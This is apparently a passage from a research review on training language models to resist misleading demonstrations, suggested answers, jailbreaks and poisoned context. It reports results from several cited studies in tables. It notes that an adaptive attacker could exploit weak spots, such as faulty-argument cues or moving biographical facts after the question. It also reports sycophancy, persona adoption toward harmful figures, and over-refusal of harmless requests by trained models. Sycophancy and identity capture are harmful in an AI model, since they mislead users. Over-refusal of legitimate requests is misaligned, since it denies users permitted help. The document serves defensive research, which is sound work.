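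The Hindsight demonstrations ask whether someone was right to take a bet. The intended answer depends on the odds. In every demonstration, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question the outcome goes against the odds. In one prompt, Michael takes a bet with a 97% chance of winning $50 and a 3% chance of losing $5, and he loses. His expected gain was 0.97 × 50 − 0.03 × 5 = $48.35, so he was right to take the bet. GPT-3.5 calculated this figure but still said he was wrong to take it. BCT reduced the effect by only a quarter relative to the control.

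Even that improvement disappeared in two variants of the training. When Chua and colleagues trained only on answers without written reasoning, the Hindsight rate was 38, slightly above the original model's 34. It was 36 when BCT data made up only 2% of a larger training mixture. Both variants still reduced the average for held-out biases by about as much as the main version did, so the failure on Hindsight isn't visible in the average.

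Of the three tests, Wrong few-shot contains a single false label, and Squares and Hindsight contain none. The results suggest that training on a user's wrong suggestions can make a model less likely to copy a wrong label or follow an accidental pattern. They do not show that it would help when a series of demonstrations has consistently false labels, such as a prompt in which every film review has a flipped label.

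#### Effects on general ability

BCT had little effect on ordinary questions. Accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control. With three correct demonstrations from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 74% to 71% in both finetuned models. The MT-Bench score hardly changed, going from 8.35 to 8.4.

The model became worse at following instructions that look like mistakes. Chua and colleagues gave it tasks that require an unusual response, such as repeating a text exactly, including its errors. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, while the control scored 49.5%. They suspect the model learned to ignore instructions that seem misleading, which would be a serious drawback for users with unusual but legitimate requests.

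### Training on outputs or on activations

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with a method that does not use a target answer at all. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on activations, the numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. It trains the model to process a misleading prompt p′ as the original model processed the clean prompt p. The loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖h(p′, t, l) − h₀(p, t, l)‖²

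Here h is the activation of the model being trained, h₀ is that of the original model, t is a token's position and l is a layer. The average covers only the final tokens that are the same in both prompts. For example, if a user's suggestion comes before a question, ACT compares the activations on the question but not those on the suggestion.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off. The researchers trained separate versions against sycophancy and jailbreaks. The sycophancy columns show how often the model avoided a wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered the same questions without the suggestion. The jailbreak columns show the share of attacks that succeeded on two test sets and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered on two others. DPO, the preference training described earlier, favours the answer to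 the clean prompt over the answer to the misleading one.

| Method | Avoids suggestion | MMLU accuracy | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

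Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so it had little room to improve. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, BCT raised avoidance from 67.8% to 79.5% and ACT raised it to 80.1%. Both finetuned models also scored slightly higher than the original model on MMLU.

BCT worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues had not included harmless requests that look suspicious in the training data, and they expect that adding some would help. The Gemini model trained to resist jailbreaks also scored 85.4% on MMLU, about five points below the original model's score in the sycophancy experiment.

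These tests are weaker evidence of transfer to new formats than the size of the effects suggests. The sycophancy test uses new questions but the same cue as in training. The jailbreak results combine attacks seen in training with unseen ones, so the attack success rate of 2.9% could reflect strong transfer to new attacks or mostly resistance to familiar ones.

### More methods and more kinds of cue

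Whether to match outputs or activations also depends on the kind of prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares BCT and ACT with two new methods. MLPCT matches activations in the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. AttCT matches attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token.

They trained five open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, to resist suggested answers. The first two columns of results show how much of the original effect remained on a held-out set and on MMLU questions. The next column shows how often the answers agreed with the user on questions about politics, philosophy and language research in which the user states an opinion, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The last column shows accuracy on plain MMLU questions, averaged over the five models.

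| Method | Effect left, held-out set | Effect left, MMLU | Agrees with user's opinion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 90% | 68.2% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% | 68.0% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% | 68.1% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% | 67.9% |
| AttCT | 2% | 8.5% | 84% | 68.8% |

ACT and AttCT almost eliminated the effect of suggested answers, but the models still agreed with most of the opinions users stated. Much of the protection was lost even though stating a view on regulation is similar to suggesting option B. The paper does not clearly define its held-out set, which may contain new questions with a familiar cue, so the near-perfect scores there are weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of cue.

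BCT did surprisingly badly, given that it removed 86% of the same effect in GPT-3.5. The amount of training may explain the difference. Gautam and colleagues used 4,000 prompts and adjusted only a small set of added weights, while Chua and colleagues used 20,000 training examples in all. The ranking of the methods may therefore not generalize.

#### Biographical facts as demonstrations

Another experiment by Gautam and colleagues is closer to in-context learning. They put up to 32 harmless questions and answers about a person's birthplace, diet, family and other life details in the prompt. With 32 such facts about harmful figures, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted the person's identity in 93% of its answers. Its average score for alignment with human values fell from 100 to 11 out of 100.

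The researchers trained the model only on facts about Hitler, using as targets the answers it gave to the same questions without the facts. They then tested it on 44 figures. After BCT, the model never adopted an identity and scored 100 for every figure, including the 43 left out of training. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same result. ACT and AttCT gave only partial protection, and MLPCT lowered the alignment scores for harmless figures from 90 to 60.

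This is strong transfer to new people, but the 19 training questions included the four test questions, and the facts had the same format in training and testing. The model may have learned how to answer those four questions whenever biographical facts come first.

In a different experiment, the result depended on the position of the facts. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, then gave it facts about five harmful figures. When the facts came before the question, the average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The researchers suggest that this training had also made the model more likely to go along with a role.

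#### Transfer between unrelated problems

Training on one problem can, it seems, also help with a quite different one. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks reduced the effect of suggested answers by 58%. But jailbreaks succeeded about as often as before (49% of the time before training and 51% after), so it is hard to say what the model had learned.

The evidence on harmful transfer is unclear. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training for calmness raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report the same figures as the percentages of harmful requests that the model refused. Depending on which description is correct, the training made the model either much less safe or much safer.

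The paper also understates changes in general ability, which it describes as within 0.02% of the original. In the sycophancy experiment, MMLU accuracy changed by up to 1.6 percentage points in individual models. After the calmness training, Gemma's score fell from 78.6% to between 74.3% and 77.5%, depending on the method. Training on ordinary instruction data lowered it to 74.8%, so this loss was not specific to consistency training. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger drop, from 59.4% to 50.6%, when the researchers used ACT to protect it against attacks that write the beginning of the assistant's answer.

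### Rewards and preferences instead of fixed answers

Nam and colleagues used DPO, rather than supervised finetuning, to train on prompts with wrong answers inserted. Compared with DPO on clean prompts, this raised accuracy by an average of 34% when the wrong answers came from the assistant and 35% when they came from the user. The corresponding gains from their reward-based training, described earlier, were 43% and 60%.

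These averages include the two data sets used for training. The table shows average accuracy on only the four new ones (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SocialIQA and MotiveBench) after three wrong replies from the assistant.

| Model | DPO: clean / with errors | Rewards: clean / with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.5 / 43.1 | 31.3 / 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8 / 19.2 | 15.2 / 42.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.5 / 53.2 | 44.3 / 51.2 |

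The three models' combined scores rose by about 30% with DPO and 47% with reward-based training. The reward-based figure depends heavily on Gemma, and DPO did slightly better on both Qwen models, so neither method consistently outperformed the other.

As with rewards, most of the gains from DPO were on the social reasoning tests, which used questions similar to those in training. For Qwen3 4B, adding errors to DPO lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 63.5% to 62.5% but raised it on MotiveBench from 41.5% to 69.9%.

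In the tests that Nam and colleagues call out-of-distribution, only the questions and subjects are new. The wrong answers appear in the prompt in the same way as in training. The study also has no version with supervised finetuning, so it cannot show whether training on rewards or preferences transfers better than training on fixed target answers.

### Unseen proportions of bad context

Real prompts often mix good and bad material in proportions that a developer cannot predict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, tested such mixtures using questions accompanied by 20 pieces of text. Some pieces were relevant, and others contained fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. GPT-4o scored each answer on how well it agreed with a reference answer and how free it was of the bad material. Response quality was the average of the two scores.

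When one of the 20 pieces was bad, the response quality of Qwen2, a small open model, fell from 74.1 to 61.9. With 19 bad pieces it fell to 47.8, so the first bad piece accounted for nearly half of the total drop.

Models given ordinary finetuning on a fixed proportion of misleading examples did well on new questions at that proportion but poorly at others, where some did worse than before training. Training on several proportions helped, but a limited selection of them was not enough for models to do well across the whole range.

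The researchers' own method, RW-Steering, trains the model to judge each piece of text in writing before it answers. The target contains the correct judgements and a good answer, and the loss covers both. To prepare the model for cases where its judgement misses something, they added training examples with at most three bad pieces, varying the positions of the bad pieces and the number of good ones.

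| Share of bad pieces | Original | Filtering | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 59.3 | 58.4 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 75% | 54.3 | 61.1 | 76.1 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

In the filtering method, the model labels the pieces and a program removes the bad ones before the model answers. This method worked well when there was little bad material but became unreliable when there was more. RW-Steering stayed between 74 and 79 at every proportion tested, perhaps because the model judges each piece separately, regardless of how many others are bad.

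The trained model also did not succeed by ignoring all the context. In a separate test with a fixed proportion of fake news, Qwen2 without any context had a response quality of about 65, which was better than the original model with mixed context (57) but worse than RW-Steering (77).

This method is promising but untested on flipped demonstrations. Its training data must be labelled to show which pieces are bad, and the tests used the same four kinds of bad material as the training data. It is also easier to recognise hate speech or a false statement on its own than to decide whether an unusual label is a mistake or part of the user's labelling scheme.

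### Transfer is not resistance to an adaptive attacker

All these experiments use test prompts that do not change in response to the trained model. They measure transfer, or whether training on some cues also helps with others. An adaptive attacker would keep changing the prompt, based on the model's responses, until one worked. Good transfer makes this harder, but these experiments do not measure how much harder.

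Such an attacker cares much less about the average over several formats than about the format the model resists least. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, the average rate for held-out biases fell to 27, but the rate for faulty arguments was still 59, so an attacker who tried all eight biases would soon settle on faulty arguments. Similarly, an attacker facing the Gemma model trained to stay calm would only need to move the biographical facts from before the question to after it.

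Repeated attempts also help the attacker. After BCT, the attack success rate for Gemini on ClearHarm was 2.9%. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 24 attempts (1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail every time while others succeed often, so the true number of attempts could be much higher or lower.

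None of the experiments in this section tests an attacker who adapts to the defence. Chua et al. study biases in ordinary reasoning, and Wang et al. study unreliable sources. Nam et al. explicitly limit their work to users without harmful intentions. Irpan et al. and Gautam et al. test attacks, but these were taken from fixed collections or generated without using the trained model's responses.

An adaptive test would give an attacker the same number of attempts against the original model, the control and the trained model. After each failure, the attacker could change the wording, order, number and kind of misleading examples. The test would measure the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Anwar and colleagues came closer to this with their small number-predicting networks, because they recomputed each training attack against the current network. But their attacker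 could alter only a few numbers, while someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole prompt.

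## Experiments that measure what is lost

Training a model to resist misleading demonstrations can reduce its general ability, as measured by benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It can also make the model worse at using context, so that it benefits less from correct demonstrations. Researchers check general ability more often, and it mostly changed little in the many-shot and consistency experiments.

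A benchmark without examples in its prompts cannot detect whether a model has lost the ability to use them. Suppose a model sorts a company's messages into "urgent" and "routine" with 60% accuracy unaided and 90% accuracy after eight correct examples. If finetuning teaches it to ignore examples, it scores 60% with or without them, so the 30-point loss appears only when the test prompts contain examples.

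A benchmark that includes demonstrations does not measure how well a model learns from them if the model can answer without them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* reports that symbol tuning raised the rate at which the largest Flan-PaLM model followed flipped labels from 20.7% to 54.7%. Yet the larger models' scores changed by only about 1% on MMLU with five demonstrations and on BIG-Bench Hard with three. Without demonstrations, MMLU scores fell by at most 1.7 points. Finetuning that made a model much less responsive to demonstrations could presumably change these scores just as little.

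### How much a wrong draft lowers accuracy

Cheng and colleagues' *Contextual Drag*, which put wrong draft solutions in the prompt, measured both sides of this trade-off. It tested 11 models on competition mathematics, and the eight open models also on science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. The table gives accuracy on the harder problems from two American mathematics competitions (13 from AIME 2025 and 21 from HMMT 2025) with zero, one or two wrong drafts in the prompt.

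| Model | AIME25: none / one / two | HMMT25: none / one / two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 / 90.4 / 92.3 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 / 81.7 / 82.7 | 91.1 / 84.8 / 85.7 |
| Nemotron 32B | 78.4 / 61.5 / 51.0 | 80.4 / 65.5 / 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 / 55.3 / 40.4 | 61.0 / 48.5 / 49.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 / 31.3 / 31.3 | 49.7 / 36.9 / 41.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 / 18.8 / 20.7 | 58.6 / 20.5 / 24.7 |

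The strongest models lost little accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half of its accuracy. Its accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers, but taking a majority vote among independent answers improved it.

Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged a draft to be wrong, it scored only 28.5% on the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% without a draft. Wang and colleagues similarly found that extra training in detecting unreliable documents did not consistently improve models' answers, because the models often used those documents anyway.

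### Finetuning on correct and incorrect drafts

Cheng and colleagues therefore tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B what to do after judging a draft. They built 40,000 training examples with correct drafts and 40,000 with incorrect ones, all on math problems. Five open models wrote the drafts, GPT-OSS-20B assessed each one, and the researchers kept only the assessments that agreed with an automatic answer checker.

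The training target combined this assessment with a solution the model had written without seeing any draft if the draft was incorrect, or with a fixed passage that reused the draft's answer if it was correct. These targets were meant to teach the model to start over after an incorrect draft and accept a correct one.

The table shows the results on four sets of 10 to 21 problems. The researchers did not publish the finetuned model's score without a draft, so the second column applies only to the original model.

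| Problems | No draft, original | Wrong draft: before / after | Correct draft: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 51.9 | 17.5 / 40.6 | 73.1 / 50.6 |
| AIME25 | 51.9 | 18.8 / 20.7 | 73.6 / 49.0 |
| HMMT24 | 40.2 | 13.3 / 19.2 | 70.3 / 44.9 |
| HMMT25 | 58.6 | 21.2 / 27.8 | 76.8 / 49.1 |

On AIME24, finetuning recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the wrong draft. On the other sets it recovered between 6% and 22%. Because only 10 problems came from AIME24, its large gain may not be typical.

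The loss with correct drafts was larger and much more consistent, at 22 to 28 points. Averaged over the four sets, finetuning gained 9.4 points when the draft was wrong and lost 25.0 when it was correct. If a share w of the drafts in some system are wrong, the average change in accuracy is

9.4w − 25.0(1 − w)

This is positive only if w is above about 0.73. On these figures, the training would help overall only in a system where nearly three quarters of the drafts are wrong.

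The loss is surprising because half of the training examples rewarded the model for reusing a correct draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the finetuned model may discard useful material too readily or spend too much effort on checking. On three of the four sets, its accuracy with a correct draft was close to the original model's accuracy without one, as one would expect if it solved the problem from scratch. But finetuning may also have made it worse at mathematics in general, and only a test without drafts could distinguish that from a reduced ability to use context. With five attempts per problem, the loss fell to between 4 and 16 points, so the model could often still reach the right answer.

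#### Cheaper alternatives

Removing an instruction from the prompt worked better for GPT-OSS-20B than the finetuning. The standard prompt told the model to check the draft step by step and give a verdict. Without that instruction, the original model scored 41.3%, 46.6%, 30.1% and 42.3% on the four sets with a wrong draft. Each score was higher than the finetuned model's, which Cheng and colleagues tested with the instruction in place. But removing the instruction lowered a smaller Nemotron model's accuracy on science questions from 35.3% to 27.5%, so it is not a general remedy.

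They also had the original model rewrite the draft before solving the problem. On three of the four sets, GPT-OSS-20B then scored higher than it had without a draft, but rewriting at least doubles the computation and gives the model a second chance at the problem.

With a wrong draft, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points, compared with 1.9 to 23.1 for supervised finetuning. Cheng and colleagues used the same problems for both, had the model write eight answers to each during reinforcement learning, and rewarded only correct final answers. They suggest that such a reward does not directly teach the model to start again after finding an error. They did not report the effect of reinforcement learning with correct drafts, where it may have lowered accuracy less than supervised finetuning did. They also do not make clear whether the training prompts contained drafts.

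Instructions in the prompt can make models more robust at the expense of usefulness too. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a test of ten models that search the web, where some pages contain planted falsehoods. A defensive prompt made all ten more robust but less useful, by amounts that varied widely between models.

#### What carries over to demonstrations

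A correct draft, unlike a demonstration, contains the answer to the model's own question, so the 25-point loss measures how well a model recognises and reuses a finished answer. It is weak evidence of how well the model learns a labelling rule from examples. A model can also check a draft line by line, but it cannot work out by checking whether the label "not a protest" is a mistake or a deliberate choice under CAMEO's definition.

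The exact figures therefore do not apply to demonstrations, but two lessons do. Balancing good and bad context in the training data does not guarantee that the model will learn to tell them apart. Researchers may also miss the loss unless they test the finetuned model with good context, bad context and no context.

### The case for following demonstrations

When a model follows flipped labels in its examples, a defender counts that as a failure, but it counted as a success in the symbol tuning experiments. People often write demonstrations to get something the model would not do by default. If a model follows examples only when they agree with what it has already learned, the examples can clarify the format but cannot teach it a new definition. On this view, a model that can't follow flipped labels has a defect that instruction tuning caused.

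Symbol tuning finetunes a model on classification examples with no instructions and arbitrary labels, which forces it to learn the task from the examples. The examples came from 22 data sets, and the labels were about 30,000 numbers, strings of characters and unrelated words. The table shows the effect on four versions of Flan-PaLM. The first two results columns give average accuracy on 11 new tasks, with instructions in the prompt. The last column shows how often the model gave the flipped label on tasks with two labels.

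| Model | Invented labels: before / after | Ordinary labels: before / after | Follows flipped labels: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.4 / 58.2 | 63.9 / 57.6 | 26.5 / 53.0 |
| 62B | 57.0 / 71.4 | 74.3 / 75.5 | 23.8 / 57.5 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 56.3 / 71.8 | 77.3 / 78.9 | 27.3 / 62.3 |
| 540B | 70.7 / 80.0 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 20.7 / 54.7 |

With invented labels, the symbol-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outperformed the original 540-billion-parameter model. Symbol tuning also made models better at working out operations on lists of numbers, such as removing the last element, although the training data contained no such tasks. More instruction tuning for the same number of steps had almost no effect on results with flipped labels, so the gain there came from the new data. Only the smallest model clearly got worse, losing about 6 points with ordinary labels, perhaps because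 it had learned to treat every label as arbitrary.

The last column shows that the models gave far fewer true answers, which is a problem for users whose examples contain labelling errors. However, these rates are only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the change may be confusion rather than a learned reversal.

A further experiment suggests that the benefit and the risk can be partly separated. The researchers retrained the three smaller models with only one type of symbol. The 62B model's accuracy with invented labels rose to almost the same level whether it trained only on character strings (70.8%) or only on words (71.4%). But it followed flipped labels only 33.5% of the time after training on strings, compared with 54.2% after training on words. The other two models showed much the same pattern.

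One plausible reason is that training with unrelated words as labels teaches the model to disregard what a label normally means, as flipped labels require, while training with meaningless strings only teaches it to read the examples. A mixture with 16% symbol-tuning data was enough for most of the improvement in learning from examples, but the tendency to follow flipped labels kept growing as the share increased. A defender who wants to keep the model using its context could therefore try a small share of meaningless strings, though the experiments did not combine them with training against misleading demonstrations.

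### Losing context utilisation without any false examples

Even correct demonstrations can teach a model to disregard its context, as happened in *Contrast Matters* when the researchers chose them at random. The translation comparison covered 32 combinations of model, language and test set.

Models trained on random demonstrations did worse than models finetuned without demonstrations when the prompt contained an example very similar to the test sentence. Tests during training showed that they steadily lost the ability to use a related example as they came to rely on their weights. Training on the most similar demonstrations preserved that ability but had the drawbacks already described.

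The proposed remedy mixes three kinds of training prompt:

- one with only random demonstrations
- one with only the most similar demonstrations
- one with a single similar demonstration among random ones

In some prompts, the researchers also inserted a paraphrase of the question with its correct answer. The proportions of the mixture mattered little within the range tested.

In a defence against override, irrelevant demonstrations could therefore cause a loss that seems to come from resisting false ones. To separate the two causes, a developer would need a control model finetuned on correct demonstrations chosen in the same way as the misleading ones. The evidence covers only prompts with at most five demonstrations and does not include classification.

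One of the paper's tests also shows that good use of context is close to letting context override what the model knows. The researchers put a paraphrase of the question in the prompt but shuffled the answers, so that the paraphrase came with a wrong one. A model that matches examples by meaning should give that wrong answer, while a model that copies blindly may give any answer in the prompt. The researchers treat this matching as genuine in-context learning, but someone trying to protect a model from false context would call it a failure.

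### Attempts to keep both abilities

#### Telling the model when a rule applies

Li and colleagues designed Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), a training method for this conflict. Some training prompts demonstrate a rule that applies to the question. Others demonstrate a false or unused rule, with wording that hints at this, such as a remark that the rule is someone's private theory. The target is always the answer under the valid rule. Many prompts come in pairs that share a question and target, but the demonstrated rule applies in only one of them.

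A model that knows the answer could get both prompts in a pair right by ignoring the examples. The training set therefore also includes ordinary few-shot tasks, where ignoring the examples increases the loss whenever the model needs them to answer.

The table compares the original models with symbol tuning and J-ICL. ICLEval tests learning from valid demonstrations. The Reality Rate is the share of true answers among those that are either true or follow the false rule.

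| Model | ICLEval: original / symbol tuning / J-ICL | Reality Rate: original / symbol tuning / J-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 67.2 / 68.7 / 73.1 | 27.7 / 26.4 / 27.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.7 / 74.9 / 76.0 | 27.5 / 9.8 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.3 / 77.2 / 78.4 | 24.1 / 8.3 / 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 / 64.7 / 69.3 | 20.5 / 20.3 / 43.3 |

J-ICL made all four models better at learning from valid demonstrations and three of them better at resisting false rules. Symbol tuning made two of the Qwen models far more likely to follow a false rule, so the defender's worry about this method is justified.

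When Li and colleagues removed all prompts with inapplicable rules, Qwen3 8B's Reality Rate fell to 17.3%, well below the original model's. Its ICLEval score also fell slightly, from 76.0% to 74.7%. In this experiment, teaching the model to reject false rules did not make it worse at learning valid ones.

This is the best evidence that a trade-off is avoidable with real demonstrations, but the protection is weak. All four J-ICL models still followed the false rule more often than they gave the true answer. Among six newer commercial and open models, only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer more often than it followed the false rule, with a Reality Rate of 55%. The gain also depended somewhat on wording. Qwen3 8B gained 6.4 points with the benchmark's original statements about the rule, but 3.2 when the researchers reworded them heavily.

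They also checked whether the model had merely learned to reject rules described with words like "private". They rewrote the questions so that the demonstrated rule explicitly applied, calling it private in one version and official in the other. The model gave the same answer to both versions 96.8% of the time, so it was not simply reacting to the label.

#### A gate inside the network

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, took a different approach. Their method, Grft, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small component that adjusts its internal activations only when the context looks unreliable. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the component replaces it with

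h + g(h) · v(h)

Here v(h) is a learned adjustment, and the gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. The model works as it did before when the gate is near 0 and applies the full adjustment when the gate is near 1.

The researchers trained this component on 200 questions, half of which Llama 2 7B could answer unaided. For the questions it could answer, they supplied a passage that agreed with the right answer, contradicted it or was irrelevant. For the rest, they supplied a helpful passage and trained the model to use it. With direct supervision, the gate learned to open only for contradictory and irrelevant passages.

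The table shows accuracy with contradictory, matching and helpful passages. It lists results for short and long versions of the contradictory and helpful passages separately. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Contradictory: short / long | Matching | Helpful: short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6 / 25.3 | 99.3 | 97.3 / 97.1 |
| Full finetuning | 32.7 / 26.9 | 95.3 | 96.3 / 93.1 |
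| LoRA | 31.7 / 27.4 | 97.7 | 95.5 / 89.8 |
| Grft without its gate | 60.4 / 45.4 | 94.1 | 89.0 / 88.4 |
| Grft | 60.9 / 61.2 | 99.1 | 98.2 / 97.0 |

Without the gate, the adjustment improved accuracy on contradictory passages but lowered it by about 8 to 9 points on helpful ones. Adding the gate kept accuracy on helpful passages at its original level. Ordinary finetuning did poorly on both kinds of passage, but 200 questions are very few for that method, so the comparison is weak evidence about finetuning on a large data set.

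The improvement with contradictory passages should be interpreted carefully, because Grft trains the model to note the contradiction and give both its own answer and the passage's, rather than to reject the passage. This suits a conversation better than software that needs a single label. The passages were also ordinary text about the question, not worked examples of other questions, and nobody has shown that such a gate could recognise a series of flipped labels.

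*TRACER* (2026), which concerns finetuning models to resist commands hidden in retrieved text, includes a harder test that places a hidden command in material that also contains valid evidence. The trained models still used the evidence accurately, so they probably had not learned to ignore the whole context. A comparable test for demonstrations would mix correct and false examples in one prompt and ask a question the model could answer only by using the correct ones.

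### When the model's own knowledge is wrong

A method that favours a model's knowledge over its context works only as well as that knowledge. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text claiming that Paris was the capital of France until 2020, when the capital moved to Marseille. The claim is false, but a true report of a recent change would read the same way. They propose that users take the answer from the context when they want newer information and the model's own answer when they suspect misinformation. This does not help a user who does not know whether the fact has changed.

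The Grft experiment used contradictory passages only for questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three, so keeping its own answer to those was always right. Questions that it got wrong all three times counted as unknown and came only with correct passages. Grft did very well on these, which suggests that the gate usually lets corrections through. But this group combines questions on which the model was guessing with any on which it had a firm but outdated belief. The gate could fail to distinguish such beliefs from sound knowledge, so those questions need a separate test.

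Demonstrations can raise the same problem. Suppose a sales tax rises from 20% to 22% after a model's training ends. A user shows it four invoices with the new rate and asks for the total on a sale of 100 euros. The right answer is 122, but a model that relies on its weights instead of the examples will answer 120. Li and colleagues' made-up law of mechanics is also a consistent rule that contradicts what the model learned in training. Their benchmark avoids the problem because its true rules come from standard textbook principles, which rarely change.

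How much a defence helps therefore depends on how often the context is right when it conflicts with the model. Suppose there are 100 conflicts in which either the examples or the model's weights are right, but not both. If the examples are right in 20 of them, a model that always answers from its weights gets 80 correct. If many facts have changed since training and the examples are right in 70, it gets only 30 correct. The examples are likely to be right in a larger share of conflicts as a model ages, so a defence that helps at release can become harmful later.

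Irpan and colleagues generate training targets from the current model to keep them from going stale, but this does not necessarily solve the problem, because a model with outdated knowledge will give outdated answers. A developer could instead build the misleading training prompts only from facts that do not change, such as arithmetic, and add prompts about changeable facts in which the model should follow a source with a more recent date. None of these experiments tested that mixture. Attackers could also exploit it by putting recent dates on false demonstrations. To resist this, the model would need evidence that attackers cannot forge, such as a reliable mark of who supplied each part of the prompt.

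## Evidence from inside the network

A finetuned model can stop giving the demonstrated answer for two reasons. Training may have removed the influence of misleading demonstrations, so that the network no longer computes the answer they suggest. Or the network may still compute that answer, and training may only have kept it from reaching the output. Both would give the same score on the prompt format used in training. They could differ on a new format, because a prompt that has a stronger effect, or acts through other parts of the network, might overcome suppression that was sufficient for the training prompts. Removing the influence of misleading demonstrations also risks weakening the model's response to valid ones, which probably depends on much of the same machinery. Activation consistency training, described earlier, aims directly at removal, but most finetuning constrains only the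 answer.

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to tell the two apart. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer contains an MLP block and several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every layer adds its results to a running total, which the model converts into next-word probabilities after the last layer. Researchers can apply the same conversion after a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer is most probable at that point.

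Such a reading is correlational, so it can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Interventions such as ablation and patching give causal evidence. Ablation switches a component off, often by setting its output to zero, and patching replaces a component's output with the one it produced on another prompt.

### Where true and false demonstrations part

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the logit lens to 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. They tested the models on 14 text classification tasks, using demonstrations with either correct or consistently swapped labels. Given 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones.

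The two kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy in the early layers, then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer. In GPT-J, this fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two data sets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. When the labels were swapped, GPT-J's answers were more accurate after layer 16 than after the final layer on all but one data set. The researchers call this overthinking. They also found it in three instruction-tuned models, so ordinary instruction tuning had not removed it.

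Stopping early would still be a poor defence. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early answers were no better than chance, which suggests that the middle layers rely on the labels' ordinary meanings. A model stopped there probably couldn't learn a new labelling scheme.

The researchers then switched off either all the attention heads or all the MLP blocks in the later layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

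| Model | Swapped labels: full / no late heads / no late MLPs | Correct labels: full / no late heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 42.0 / 46.1 / 42.9 | 54.2 / 54.1 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4 / 47.6 / 38.0 | 65.5 / 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2 / 44.4 / 44.8 | 61.7 / 60.9 |

Removing the late attention heads recovered 10 points in GPT-J, with little downside, but recovered nothing in GPT-NeoX. The evidence that these heads are harmful therefore comes mainly from the smaller models.

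Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads". When the question is about a beet and the prompt labels other vegetables "sport", such a head attends to those labels and makes "sport" more likely. They identified five of these heads in GPT-J using a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, then switched them off on the 14 real tasks by setting their outputs to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels on average, with only a small loss on correct prompts. The heads therefore contribute to the effect on many tasks, but most of the gap remained. The search may have missed some of the responsible components, and zeroing a head can itself disrupt the network, which doesn't normally receive such values. The experiment also left out tasks such as CAMEO's, where a model has to copy labels that contradict ordinary usage.

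### A correct answer that later layers override

Liu reports a similar sequence for prompts in which every example has the same label. In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens ranked the correct answer, "dog", above "cat" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, even when all eight examples were labeled "cat". By layer 14 of 16, the figure had dropped to 0%. Liu concludes that the network encodes the correct answer and later overrides it.

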